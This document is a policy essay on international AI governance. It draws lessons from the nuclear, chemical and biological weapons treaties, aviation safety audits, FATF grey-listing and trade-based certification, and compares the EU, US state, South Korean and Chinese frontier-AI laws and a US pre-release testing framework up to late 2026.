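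Carrying out a treaty can take years, even in a country with capable regulators. The United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, and Congress passed the implementing law in October 1998. Detailed regulations followed at the end of 1999, and inspections of American chemical companies began in 2000. Legislators can also weaken a commitment while carrying it out. The American law lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds, although the convention gives members no such right.

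Since the chemical industry is large and mostly harmless, the convention sorts the chemicals of greatest concern into three lists called schedules:

| Schedule | What it covers | Example | Main control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weapons and close precursors with few other uses | Sarin | A state may hold at most 1 tonne in total, for research, medicine or protection |
| 2 | Dangerous chemicals with modest commercial use | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and in making mustard gas | Declaration above 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical |
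| 3 | Dangerous chemicals that industry makes in bulk | Phosgene, used in plastics | Declaration above 30 tonnes |

A company whose factory makes 12 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year must report this to the national authority, because it is more than 1 tonne. The authority includes it in the country's annual declaration to the OPCW. Because the factory also makes more than 10 tonnes, the OPCW may inspect it with 48 hours' notice. The inspectors check that production matches the declaration, that nobody is diverting the chemical, and that the factory makes nothing from Schedule 1. A factory that makes half a tonne is exempt from this reporting and inspection, but its managers would still go to prison for making a weapon.

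The schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention only determine who must report and who receives inspectors. The ban itself covers any toxic chemical unless its purpose is permitted and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Chlorine is not on any schedule because water companies use it widely, but using it to kill people violates the convention. OPCW investigators concluded that Syrian government forces used chlorine this way after Syria had joined the convention and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of declared weapons.

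The Chemical Weapons Convention has weak points similar to those of the nuclear system. Any member can demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" anywhere in another member's territory, but none did in the convention's first 25 years, perhaps because a failed accusation would be embarrassing and might invite retaliation. National implementation is also uneven. In the early 2020s, the OPCW found that nearly all members had named a national authority but only about three in five had legislation covering all the basic measures, evidently because passing a criminal law and training people to enforce it is much harder than naming an authority.

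### Resolution 1540 and laws for everyone

Treaties bind only the states that join them, and they were designed mainly to restrain governments. In early 2004 investigators exposed a network that the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan had used to sell nuclear technology to several countries through private companies and workshops abroad. The Security Council responded in April with Resolution 1540, which binds every UN member because the Council adopted it under Chapter VII of the UN Charter.

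UN Security Council Resolution 1540 requires all states to adopt and enforce laws that forbid private individuals and groups from making, acquiring, transporting or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also account for and physically protect related materials, police their borders, and control exports. Each government can write laws that suit its own legal system. The Council adopted the resolution unanimously, though some governments objected that its fifteen members were legislating for the whole world.

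A committee of the Council's fifteen members tracks the results with the help of a small group of experts. For each country, they fill in a matrix of several hundred possible measures, drawing on the government's own reports and published laws. By 2022 more than 180 states had reported at least once, and the Council has extended the committee's mandate to 2032. The committee also connects governments that need help drafting laws or training customs officers with others that offer it.

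These reports show where laws are missing, and a government that wants to improve can use its matrix as a checklist. But the committee does not inspect factories, investigate smuggling or punish states. A country can fill a row of the matrix with a statute that its police have never used. The number of reports therefore measures participation but not how many smugglers the resolution has stopped.

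### Biological weapons without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975, 22 years before the Chemical Weapons Convention, and has over 180 member states. It bans biological weapons completely and requires members to take national measures against them. It has no inspectors and no equivalent of the OPCW, only a support office with a handful of staff. Members have agreed to exchange information on their laboratories each year, and about half do so. A member that suspects another of violating the treaty can complain to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action.

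The Soviet Union, one of the convention's three depositaries, secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history after signing it. Russia's president acknowledged the programme in 1992. Members then spent years negotiating an inspection protocol, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials argued that inspections would miss a determined cheat and expose commercial and defence secrets.

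The technical part of that argument is fairly strong. A vaccine plant and a weapons plant can use the same equipment, and a laboratory can grow a large quantity of bacteria from a tiny sample, so weighing the stock proves little. But the Soviet case shows the danger of giving up on inspection altogether, since a government could break the ban for years with little risk that anyone would prove it.

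### What carries over to AI

The value of these precedents depends on whether AI has objects that inspectors can count, who owns them, how quickly they change, and whether civilian and dangerous uses look different. The answers differ between the hardware that trains models and the models themselves:

| | Nuclear material | Listed chemicals | AI chips and training runs | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
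| **Can inspectors count it?** | Yes, by weight and isotope | Mostly, from production records | Chips yes, computation only partly | No |
| **Who owns it?** | Governments and licensed operators | Private companies | Mostly a few large companies | The developer, or anyone with a copy |
| **How fast do the relevant limits change?** | Hardly at all | Slowly | Within months | Within months |
| **Do dangerous uses look different?** | Largely, by enrichment | Partly, by type, quantity and purpose | Rarely | Partly, through tests of capability |

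The nuclear comparison works best for hardware. Belfield points out that between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide make each of the dual-use goods on the nuclear suppliers' control list, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. Counting chips is therefore a plausible starting point for verification, but measuring what people do with them is harder. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that European, American and British policies have all relied on developers' own figures for training compute, with no independent technical check like the one nuclear inspectors make when they compare an operator's records with the plant.

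Model weights resemble pathogens more than uranium because they can be copied. An inventory check can reveal the theft of 25 kg of uranium, but it can't detect that someone has copied a file of weights, because the original is still there. Rules on weights therefore have to concentrate on preventing theft and on deciding beforehand which models developers may release.

The OPCW has inspected private chemical companies for decades, so private ownership is less of an obstacle than it may seem. The chemical convention is a better guide than the NPT both on this point and on who submits to inspection. The NPT largely exempts the five most advanced nuclear powers from compulsory inspection and concentrates on everyone else. An AI treaty that copied this would exempt the United States and China, where most of the frontier developers work, and inspect countries that have no frontier models. The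 United States and China would be harder to persuade to accept equal obligations, but without them inspectors would not reach most frontier developers.

The speed of change is a more serious difficulty. The IAEA's glossaries of 2001 and 2022 list identical significant quantities, because the amount of plutonium in a bomb depends on physics. Nothing similar fixes the amount of computation a given AI capability requires, and treaties adapt slowly. An amendment to the NPT needs approval from a majority of all parties, including every nuclear-weapon state and every party on the IAEA's board. The chemical convention has a quicker procedure for changing its schedules, but after an attack with a Novichok nerve agent in England in March 2018, the new entries did not take effect until June 2020. At the fivefold yearly growth mentioned earlier, frontier training compute would increase more than thirtyfold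 in that time. But the NPT contains no figure for a significant quantity, so the IAEA can revise the number without reopening the treaty. An AI agreement should likewise keep its compute threshold out of the treaty text and let a technical body change it within weeks.

The reasoning behind the timeliness goals also applies to AI. Belfield notes that the most capable systems take months to train. If a prohibited run needed three months, monthly checks could catch it before it finished. But a thief can copy stolen weights and start running them within hours, which is faster than any realistic inspection schedule.

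Inspectors would have most trouble telling dangerous AI work from ordinary work. Power reactors generally use uranium enriched to about 5%, and weapons use about 90%, so inspectors can learn a good deal about what a plant could be for by measuring enrichment. Computing has no such marker. In one set of experiments, software identified AI training with 95% accuracy from data such as power use and network traffic, but researchers haven't tested this systematically against operators who disguise their work. Power use alone can't distinguish AI training from climate modelling. Even a perfect detector of training would not show whether a model will help design medicines or nerve agents, and often the same model could do both. AI institutes can help by testing finished models for dangerous abilities, but a model that finds software flaws is useful to both defenders and attackers. The chemical convention's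 approach seems the most promising. A law could ban harmful purposes in general terms, while a short, frequently revised list determined which developers must report and admit inspectors.

UN Security Council Resolution 1540 is the nearest precedent for dealing with criminals who misuse publicly available models. It already covers anyone who uses AI to develop a biological weapon, because it bans the act regardless of the tools used. A similar resolution could oblige every state to outlaw other acts, such as the theft of model weights, and give poorer countries help with drafting and enforcement. But the United States and China can both veto new resolutions, so the Council is unlikely to impose duties that either of them opposes, especially on their own developers.

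North Korea's withdrawal suggests that an AI treaty also needs a clause on leaving. If members receive chips or model access in exchange for accepting inspections, a state could take these benefits and then withdraw. The treaty could continue to require inspections of any hardware the state acquired as a member, and suppliers could stop maintenance and new deliveries as soon as it gave notice of withdrawal. Neither measure would recover model weights the state had already copied, so it would be safer for members to share access to sensitive models through an interface and keep the weights in their own countries.

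## How aviation and finance enforce shared standards through market access

Civil aviation and banking rely more on market access to enforce shared standards, while the nuclear and chemical treaties leave punishment mostly to diplomats and the Security Council. Governments agree on a common standard, each writes its own laws to meet it, and auditors check whether the laws and the officials behind them work. If a country does badly in an audit, its airlines may be unable to open new routes abroad, or foreign banks may become wary of customers from that country. Trager and colleagues want to regulate civilian AI in a similar way.

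### Auditing the aviation regulator

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, writes minimum standards on matters such as pilots' licences and the airworthiness of aircraft. Its members put these standards into national law. ICAO's auditors then examine each country's government aviation authority, rather than auditing airlines or airports directly. By January 2025, ICAO had carried out audits or similar checks in 187 states, which oversee 99% of international air traffic.

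The auditors look for eight elements. They check whether a state has an aviation law, detailed regulations, an authority with defined functions, qualified staff and technical guidance. They also check whether it licenses companies and people, keeps inspecting them, and resolves safety problems. The auditors work through a standard list of questions, and the state's score is the percentage of applicable questions it satisfies. The world average in 2025 was 69%, according to ICAO's *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation's progress and its most urgent challenge*.

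Because every question counts equally, a missing manual can lower the score as much as missing inspections. ICAO therefore issues a separate warning, called a significant safety concern, when a state lets someone operate below the minimum requirements and this creates an immediate risk to international aviation. It shares the details with all member states, which decide for themselves how to respond.

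In aviation oversight, states do worst at resolving known problems, keeping enough qualified technical staff, and inspecting companies after licensing them. New AI regulators will probably struggle with the same tasks. ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026) records 2,862 new findings from 20 audits and related activities in 2025, and only 985 closed. ICAO has also trained more than 110 auditors to judge whether documented safety management processes have any effect in practice.

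### What a failed US assessment costs

National regulators can stop foreign airlines from landing in their countries, a power ICAO lacks. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has assessed foreign regulators itself since 1992, using a process described in its *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program*. When a foreign airline applies to fly to the United States, or to carry a US airline's code on its flights, the FAA checks the regulator in the airline's home country. A small team of inspectors and a lawyer usually spends a week there with a checklist based on ICAO's eight elements.

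A country must satisfy all eight to be in Category 1. If it fails one, it goes into Category 2. Its airlines can then keep their existing US services but can't expand them, and airlines without US services can't start any.

The penalty applies to every airline from the country, including well-run ones, which gives those airlines a reason to press their government for a better regulator. Governments do respond to the threat of a downgrade. Mexico, for example, gave its aviation authority more money and 100 new staff to avert one, as the German trade site airliners.de reports in *FAA-Herabstufung*. In November 2026 the FAA spent five days auditing India's regulator, and IANS expected the result to strongly influence whether India keeps its Category 1 rating (*FAA to audit India's aviation safety oversight framework this week*, 2026). Air India was the only Indian airline flying directly to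 the United States at the time.

The FAA's first assessments found two-thirds of regulators deficient. By 2022, 90% of rated countries were in Category 1, according to an FAA policy statement in the Federal Register (2022). Some of the improvement is surely real, but these two figures don't show how much. Countries leave the list once their airlines have no US business and their regulators have stopped dealing with the FAA, so the 90% leaves out many of the countries least likely to pass. The FAA is therefore too generous in calling the figure broad evidence that the programme works. The countries still in Category 2 in April 2025 included Bangladesh and six small Caribbean states that share one aviation authority, according to the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025).

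The FAA has also had trouble deciding when the penalty should start. In 2022 it announced that it would freeze a country's US services at their current level as soon as it told that country's regulator of a serious concern, before completing a reassessment. It suspended this policy in August 2024 after receiving questions about it, and asked for public comments, according to the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2024). An early freeze protects passengers but may penalise a country that has done nothing wrong. AI regulators would find the timing harder to decide, because a dangerous model can spread during the months that a fair hearing takes.

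### Peer review and the grey list in finance

The G7 governments founded the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to fight money laundering, and later expanded its mandate to include terrorist financing. It has about 40 members, but more than 200 countries and territories have committed to its 40 recommendations, mostly through regional bodies. Under the recommendations, which are not a treaty, governments should, for example, require banks to identify their customers and report suspicious transactions.

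Experts from other governments carry out the evaluations. They study a country's laws, visit for about two weeks, and give two sets of grades. One set covers whether the laws meet each of the 40 recommendations, and the other covers 11 practical outcomes, such as whether the authorities confiscate criminals' money. The members then debate and adopt the report.

FATF places countries with very poor grades under observation for a period and may then put them on a public list. In the round of evaluations that began in the mid-2010s, it could consider listing a country that failed 20 of the 40 recommendations or got the lowest grade on six of the 11 outcomes. A country on the "grey list" agrees to an action plan and reports on its progress. South Africa joined the list in February 2023 and left in October 2025, after completing 22 required actions. A "black list" covers the worst cases, such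 as North Korea, against which FATF asks its members to take countermeasures.

Most of the pressure on grey-listed countries comes from banks and investors, who treat the list as a warning and respond with extra checks, higher charges or closed accounts. They do this even though FATF doesn't ask anyone to cut those countries off. Because the pressure comes from private firms, the penalty is easy for governments to impose but hard for them to control.

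The best-known estimate of grey-listing's effect comes from *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), by Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold of the International Monetary Fund. They compared capital flows into 89 emerging and developing countries between 2000 and 2017, using machine learning to choose which other economic conditions to control for. Grey-listing reduced capital inflows by 7.6% of GDP on average. In a $100 billion economy, that means $7.6 billion less foreign money coming in, though output doesn't fall by that amount. Foreign direct investment fell by 3.0% of GDP.

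These are very large effects, and I would not plan policy around the exact figure.

 

Corruption or political turmoil can put a country on the list and also frighten investors, and statistical controls may not fully separate the effect of listing from the effect of those problems. *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (2016), by Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramäki, used a different kind of data, records from SWIFT, the network banks use for international payment messages, and found a smaller effect. Listed countries received up to 10% fewer payments from abroad but sent as many as before. Both studies suggest that listing harms countries, but the size of the harm remains quite uncertain.

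### Laws on paper and costs for poorer countries

Countries that fear being put on FATF's list pass laws. Trager and colleagues cite FATF's own figures, in which compliance with the 40 recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. But these laws can have little effect in practice. In the same FATF review, about half of countries had adequate laws for identifying a company's real owners, but only 9% were achieving the intended result.

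For *Global Shell Games* (2014), Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested whether firms that set up companies for clients follow international standards, which require them to identify each company's real owner. They posed as customers and sent more than 7,400 emails to such firms in over 180 countries. In nearly half of the replies, firms did not ask for proper identification, and in 22% they asked for none. Firms in tax havens and in developing countries followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States.

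Yet poorer countries have made up most of the grey list. They have fewer officials to write laws and prepare for evaluations, and their banks depend more on a handful of large foreign banks. A foreign bank that earns little from a small country may find it cheaper to leave than to check each customer, and its departure also cuts off migrants sending money home. FATF has acknowledged these side effects. In October 2024 it changed its criteria so that it would normally list the least developed countries only if they posed a significant risk.

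An AI regime could easily repeat these mistakes. A country could copy a model law, appoint a regulator with three employees, and pass an audit based mainly on documents. Auditors could instead ask to see the regulator's recent decisions, or test whether its staff can find a known flaw in an AI model. They could also start with countries that have AI developers or large data centres, since a country with neither has little to regulate.

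### Certifying countries for AI

The International AI Organization that Trager and colleagues propose would develop standards together with companies and national regulators. It would then certify countries, checking both that their laws meet the standards and that their regulators can enforce them. As one possible standard, the proposal sketches three kinds of licence:

- for developing and deploying models trained with more than about 10²⁴ operations;
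- for companies that use more than a set amount of training compute;
- for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips, which could not serve unlicensed developers.

The compute figure is one hundredth of the threshold Belfield described a year later, and under the proposal regulators would keep adjusting it. A small country could ask the organisation to monitor companies on its behalf, but its own courts would still impose the penalties.

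Participating countries would use their own trade laws to give other countries an incentive to join. They would ban imports of products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and ban exports of inputs such as advanced chips to those countries. A certified country still might not receive chips, because governments also restrict exports for other reasons.

In a stronger version of the proposal, a country must adopt these trade restrictions to be certified itself. Normally, each government would rather let others bear the cost of punishing a violator. Under this rule, punishment is the default, and a government would have to organise support to stop it. But this version is harder to launch, and Trager and colleagues concede that if a key market left, the agreement could fall back to the weaker version or collapse.

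The case for linking AI safety standards to trade draws on a 2022 review of treaty research by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, which found that most treaties had failed to achieve their aims. Trade and finance treaties were the exception, and enforcement provisions seemed to help in other fields. This evidence is encouraging but indirect, because the success of treaties that open trade doesn't show that restricting trade would make a safety treaty succeed.

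Trager and colleagues wanted the 2023 summit to start a process that would settle the organisation's structure within six months. The summit produced a voluntary declaration instead, and governments have not created the organisation. Parts of the idea have reappeared separately. Belfield's chip agreement uses export restrictions. In January 2025 the US government issued a rule that sorted countries into three groups for access to AI chips, but the sorting was based mainly on their relations with Washington and involved no audit of how they regulated AI. The next administration dropped the rule that May. Under the EU's AI Act, companies must meet safety duties to enter a large market, but these duties apply to companies and their models regardless of how well their home countries regulate AI. National AI institutes test models together but do not certify anyone.

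### When a trade penalty works

In the earlier two-country example, a country whose partner had safeguards lost 4 units by adopting them and 3 by declining. Suppose a country with safeguards now restricts trade with one that lacks them. The country without safeguards loses 2 more units and, for simplicity, the country imposing the restriction loses nothing.

| | B adopts safeguards | B does not |
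|---|---|---|
| **A adopts safeguards** | A loses 4, B loses 4 | A loses 7, B loses 5 |
| **A does not** | A loses 5, B loses 7 | A loses 6, B loses 6 |

If B adopts safeguards, A now loses 4 by doing the same and 5 by declining, so A adopts them. Any penalty above 1 unit has this effect. But if B has no safeguards, it imposes no penalty, and A still loses 7 by adopting them alone and 6 by declining. So it is still stable for both countries to decline, even though each would lose less if both adopted safeguards.

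One of them could go first. If A goes first, it loses 4 when B follows and 7 when B doesn't. A loses 6 by waiting, so going first is better if the chance that B follows is above one in three. B has good reason to follow if it believes A will impose the penalty. It may doubt this, because in practice A's own businesses would lose access to B's AI products and would lobby against the ban.

The penalty for staying out grows with the club's share of the world market. Suppose there are many countries with the same costs and risks as before, and a country loses 0.4 units for every tenth of the world market that closes to it. Staying out still saves it 1 unit, so the penalty exceeds this saving only if the other countries in the club hold more than 25% of the market. If they hold less, a member gains by leaving.

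The distribution of the market matters as well as the total. These two clubs both hold 60% of it:

| Club | Member thinking of leaving | Market held by the rest | Penalty for leaving | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One country with 40%, twenty with 1% each | A small country | 59% | 2.36 | Stay |
| | The large country | 20% | 0.80 | Leave |
| Two countries with 30% each | Either country | 30% | 1.20 | Stay |

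In the first club, the small countries can't punish the large one enough to keep it in. Once it leaves, each of them faces a penalty of only 0.76 and gains by leaving too. A club that includes a very large market is therefore stable only if its other members together have more than 25% of the world market. Many small countries could make up that share, but one or two more large markets would reach it far more easily.

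Weak audits raise the requirement. If auditors recognise a sham regulator only half the time, the penalty must exceed 2 units and the rest of the club must hold more than half the market, so the two-country club in the table would fail.

A large enough club can also force countries to join even when joining leaves them worse off. A government that estimates the risk at 0.1 disasters per country, rather than the example's 0.3, would join if the penalty for staying out were above 3 units. By its own estimate, it would then lose 4 units, compared with 2 if no country had safeguards. That government will probably comply as little as it can, and it has a fair complaint if it had no say in the standards. Paying for its regulator, or giving the country access to AI services, would reduce both problems.

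### Borders, trade law and the largest powers

An aircraft has to land at an airport, where officials can turn it away, but AI services arrive over the internet. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods and that export controls would have to evolve. Physical goods can also be hard to check, because a car part designed with uncertified AI may look like any other. Regulators would have to trace the AI used at each stage of production, much as forestry auditors trace certified wood from the forest to the shop.

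The penalty deters a country through lost sales, so it can work even if some uncertified services get across the border. Banks, hospitals and large manufacturers, the customers who pay the most, will mostly obey a ban on such services. Governments can also act against cloud platforms and payment companies. The penalty is much weaker against a developer that gives its model weights away and earns little abroad. Restrictions on chips would put more pressure on that developer if it still depends on foreign suppliers.

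World Trade Organization (WTO) rules let members restrict trade when necessary to protect life or health, or when they consider it necessary for essential security, although a 2019 WTO panel held that it could review security claims. To judge whether a measure is necessary, panels weigh the importance of its aim, how much it contributes to that aim, how much it restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available. Trager and colleagues think AI controls would probably pass if they were effective and followed international standards.

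That seems optimistic about two of the four factors. A ban contributes little to safety if anyone can download the same model for free. And a careful company from an uncertified country could propose that the importing government instead test its model and admit it if it passes. The government would then have to show why testing individual models isn't enough, for example because the home regulator must also watch how the developer secures the weights and updates the model. Aviation avoids much of this argument because, under the 1944 Chicago Convention, no scheduled international airline may enter a country without that country's permission. Governments may worry less about losing a case over a ban than about retaliation, as the WTO's appeals body has been unable to hear cases since 2019.

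The hardest objection to answer is that the largest powers might refuse to take part. Certification requires less of them than international inspection of laboratories, because their own regulators would handle the companies' secrets. But auditors can't tell whether a regulator is competent without seeing some of its work, and rival governments may suspect the auditors of spying. Even a standard can reveal sensitive information if setting it well requires knowledge of the latest training methods. Trager and colleagues suggest limiting sensitive material to a few trusted staff, as the IAEA does with national intelligence, or letting a state recommend a standard without explaining the technical reason. They admit that these measures won't fully solve the problem, and that the great powers' interests diverge more on AI than on aviation.

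FATF's experience suggests that a great power may accept an evaluation and still escape the penalty. In 2016 FATF's evaluators gave the United States the lowest grade for preventing the misuse of companies with hidden owners, but FATF never put the country on its grey list. Congress passed a law in 2021 requiring companies to report their owners, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies. Few banks could treat the United States as they treat a small grey-listed country, and a certification club for AI would have the same difficulty penalizing any member whose market the others could not give up.

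## Writing national AI rules that other countries can recognise

A government can already write its AI rules so that foreign regulators can use the results, though a certification club for whole countries is a distant prospect. The usual arrangement is mutual recognition, in which one country accepts another's tests, audits or licences as meeting its own rules. Medicines regulators have done this for years. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and its European counterparts used to inspect many of the same drug factories, but under an agreement that took effect in November 2017, each side can rely on the other's inspections. The FDA assessed each EU country's medicines regulator before relying on its inspections, and completed the last assessment in July 2019. Both sides kept the right to inspect a factory themselves.

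For AI, each country's law would have to define risks and incidents in terms that match its partner's, and set thresholds that cover roughly the same models. It would have to require companies and testers to produce evidence detailed enough for a foreign official to rely on. It would also have to allow the regulator to send confidential information abroad and give it the power to act on a partner's warning.

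### The laws at the end of 2026

| Law | Start date | Models under the strictest duties | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | August 2, 2025 for general-purpose models; the European Commission can enforce these duties since August 2, 2026 | Above 10²⁵ operations, or designated by the Commission | Outside evaluation under the code of practice, with exceptions |
| California SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | Above 10²⁶ operations, from developers with revenue above $500 million | Optional |
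| New York RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Same as California | Optional |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 1, 2027; safety plans and audits from January 1, 2028 | Same as California | Yearly independent audit |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | January 22, 2026 | At least 10²⁶ operations, plus further criteria | None required |
| China's generative AI measures | August 15, 2023 | Services that can influence public opinion, at any level of compute | Security assessment and registration with the government |

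New York and Illinois have signed their laws, but neither law is in force yet. The EU gives providers until August 2027 to bring models that were on its market before August 2025 into compliance.

The EU presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The EU's AI Act describes these duties broadly, and a voluntary code of practice fills in the details. Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they comply.

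The American state laws follow a template that California wrote first. Under SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a large developer must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. It must also summarise its risk assessments whenever it releases a frontier model, and update the state every three months on risks from models it uses internally. These duties apply only to developers that meet the $500 million revenue test, but a smaller company that uses more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model must publish basic facts about it and report serious incidents.

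New York first passed a different bill, then replaced it with one much closer to California's. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the two states now require identical safety plans and transparency reports. Illinois also copied most of the template. Connecticut used the same thresholds in a law that protects whistleblowers, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

South Korea requires developers above its threshold to assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, prepare for accidents and send the results to the science ministry. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the ministry promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A foreign regulator could find the reports useful, but the fines may not be enough to make companies write them carefully.

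China's rules are binding and older than the others, but much harder to match with foreign law. A company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before it offers the public a service that could influence opinion. The assessments deal largely with prohibited content, so a Chinese registration gives a foreign official little evidence about whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. The rules also exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the public in China. The State Council put a general AI law on its legislative plan in 2023, but China still has no such law. A future law could cover dangerous capabilities, which would give other countries something to compare with their own tests.

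### Four common duties in nine frameworks

The broadest recent comparison is CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, by Laura Caroli and Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. It covers developments up to June 2026 and compares nine frameworks:

- six state bills, namely the laws of California, New York and Illinois, pending bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, and California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024;
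- the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice;
- the voluntary commitments that AI companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit;
- a proposal by Anthropic, which CSIS chose over other companies' frameworks because Anthropic wrote it as a recommendation to legislators.

All nine frameworks require developers to adopt a written safety plan, assess the risks of their models, reduce those risks, and publish the plan, often with sensitive parts removed. Every framework except Anthropic's also includes security measures such as protecting model weights.

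The sample is too narrow to support CSIS's claim that this is an emerging global baseline. Six of the nine frameworks are American state bills whose drafters copied from one another, and Anthropic designed its proposal to influence such bills. China and South Korea are missing. CSIS also explains that many of the same experts, companies and campaign groups worked on both the European and American texts. The comparison is therefore good evidence that the EU and several American states could accept one another's safety plans, but it can't show that governments elsewhere reached the same conclusions independently.

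The frameworks differ much more over which models and dangers they cover. In May 2026, CSIS counted three models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations in Epoch AI's estimates, and around fifteen with between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. The count probably misses some recent models, because developers rarely publish their training compute. At the fivefold yearly growth mentioned earlier, the compute used in frontier training runs grows tenfold in about 17 months, so the difference between the thresholds is temporary for companies at the frontier. But a company that stays at 5 × 10²⁵ could have European duties and no American ones for years.

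The American laws cover weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, and cyberattacks and other serious crimes that a model commits with little human oversight. The EU's code adds large-scale manipulation and risks to fundamental rights. The American laws also define catastrophe narrowly, as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

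CSIS somewhat exaggerates the difference when it contrasts this definition with the EU's list of serious incidents, which includes a single death. The American definition determines which dangers a company must plan for, while the European list determines which events it must report. In all three states, a company must also report a loss of control that injures just one person.

Gaps remain, though. Suppose hackers use a model to destroy a power company's control systems, causing $300 million of damage but no injuries. The developer would probably have to report this in the EU, but California law would not require it to. A Californian regulator that relied on the reports it received might never learn of an attack that its European partner was already investigating.

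Jurisdictions differ on whether to require outside audits. California's legislators added a requirement for outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 and later removed it. New York's first bill also included such a requirement, but the final law doesn't. Illinois kept its requirement. The EU's code asks companies to use outside evaluators unless a model is similar to one already considered safe or they can't find qualified experts.

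### Evidence that a foreign regulator can use

A regulator can rely on a foreign test only if it knows which version of the model the testers used, what they tried, how long they spent and who paid them. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* comes closest to requiring this. It bars auditors from having a financial interest in the developer and bars the developer from making payment depend on the result. The auditor's report must explain its methods, name the people involved, disclose conflicts of interest and carry the lead auditor's signature. Developers must also publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, which should make them easier to compare across countries.

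But the Illinois auditor checks whether the company obeyed the law and followed its own plan. If the plan sets a low standard, the company can pass the audit with a dangerous model. The company may also remove trade secrets and American national security information from both the published report and the copy it gives the state. A foreign regulator would learn whether the company's procedures work, but little about what the model can do. It would have to get the test results another way.

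The laws differ in whether officials can send such information abroad:

| Law | Who may receive confidential reports |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Foreign regulators that have a confidentiality agreement with the EU or a member state |
| California SB 53 | The legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies |
| New York RAISE Act | "Other governmental entities", at the regulator's discretion |
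| Illinois SB 315 | Almost the same list as California's |

New York State Senate's *S. 8828* could be read to include foreign regulators, but it doesn't explicitly include them, and an official might reasonably hesitate to share a company's secrets on that reading. California and Illinois could solve the problem by adding approved foreign regulators to their lists of recipients. Both states already tell officials to weigh trade secrets and national security before sharing a report, and those safeguards could apply to foreign recipients too.

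Information is of limited use to an official who can't act on it. If a partner warned the European Commission about a dangerous model, the Commission could evaluate the model itself, require the developer to reduce the risk, and restrict the model's availability or withdraw it from the market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $2 billion in revenue, the maximum would be about $60 million, while New York and Illinois can fine the same company at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

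The American laws also punish a narrower set of failures. If European testers found that a model could help someone make a nerve agent, California's attorney general could sue the developer if it had lied about the risk or ignored its own safety plan, but SB 53 gives no official the power to take the model off the market. A state that wants to act on foreign findings would need a further provision, such as a requirement that developers investigate credible warnings from recognised regulators and report back within a fixed time.

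### Voluntary testing by the US government

Most of the leading American developers also deal with the federal government, which has no comparable statute. The text of President Trump's June 2 executive order appears in Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It told officials to set up a voluntary arrangement that works as follows:

1. The National Security Agency (NSA) maintains classified tests of hacking ability and decides what result makes a model a "covered frontier model".
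2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government together choose the partners, who can use the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The order rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence. CAISI, the federal AI institute, has separate voluntary agreements with companies to test models before release. CSIS lists Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI as new participants alongside Anthropic and OpenAI. Companies can leave these agreements, so foreign regulators can't count on a CAISI result for every new model.

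Officials finished the framework by August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found it still unpublished in September. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) describes it as a "secret, de facto licensing system". The government could already block a release by other means. In June it used export controls to stop people without US citizenship from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which the Center says took both off the market for weeks. OpenAI later agreed to a controlled release of GPT-5.6.

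"Licensing" doesn't accurately describe the order, but it describes the pressure on the largest American companies fairly well. A developer that has watched a competitor lose two products for weeks may not feel free to decline a voluntary review. However, the arrangement doesn't work as a general licence. According to the Center, the framework exempts Chinese open-weight models, so the government restricts them less than American ones.

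The secrecy also puts small companies at a disadvantage, because they can't prepare for rules that only their bigger competitors have read. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview, and that a coalition from the left and right wants the document published.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the government in September. On October 30, however, the government refused to release them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) adds that the government withheld 60 pages, including a seven-page framework dated July 31.

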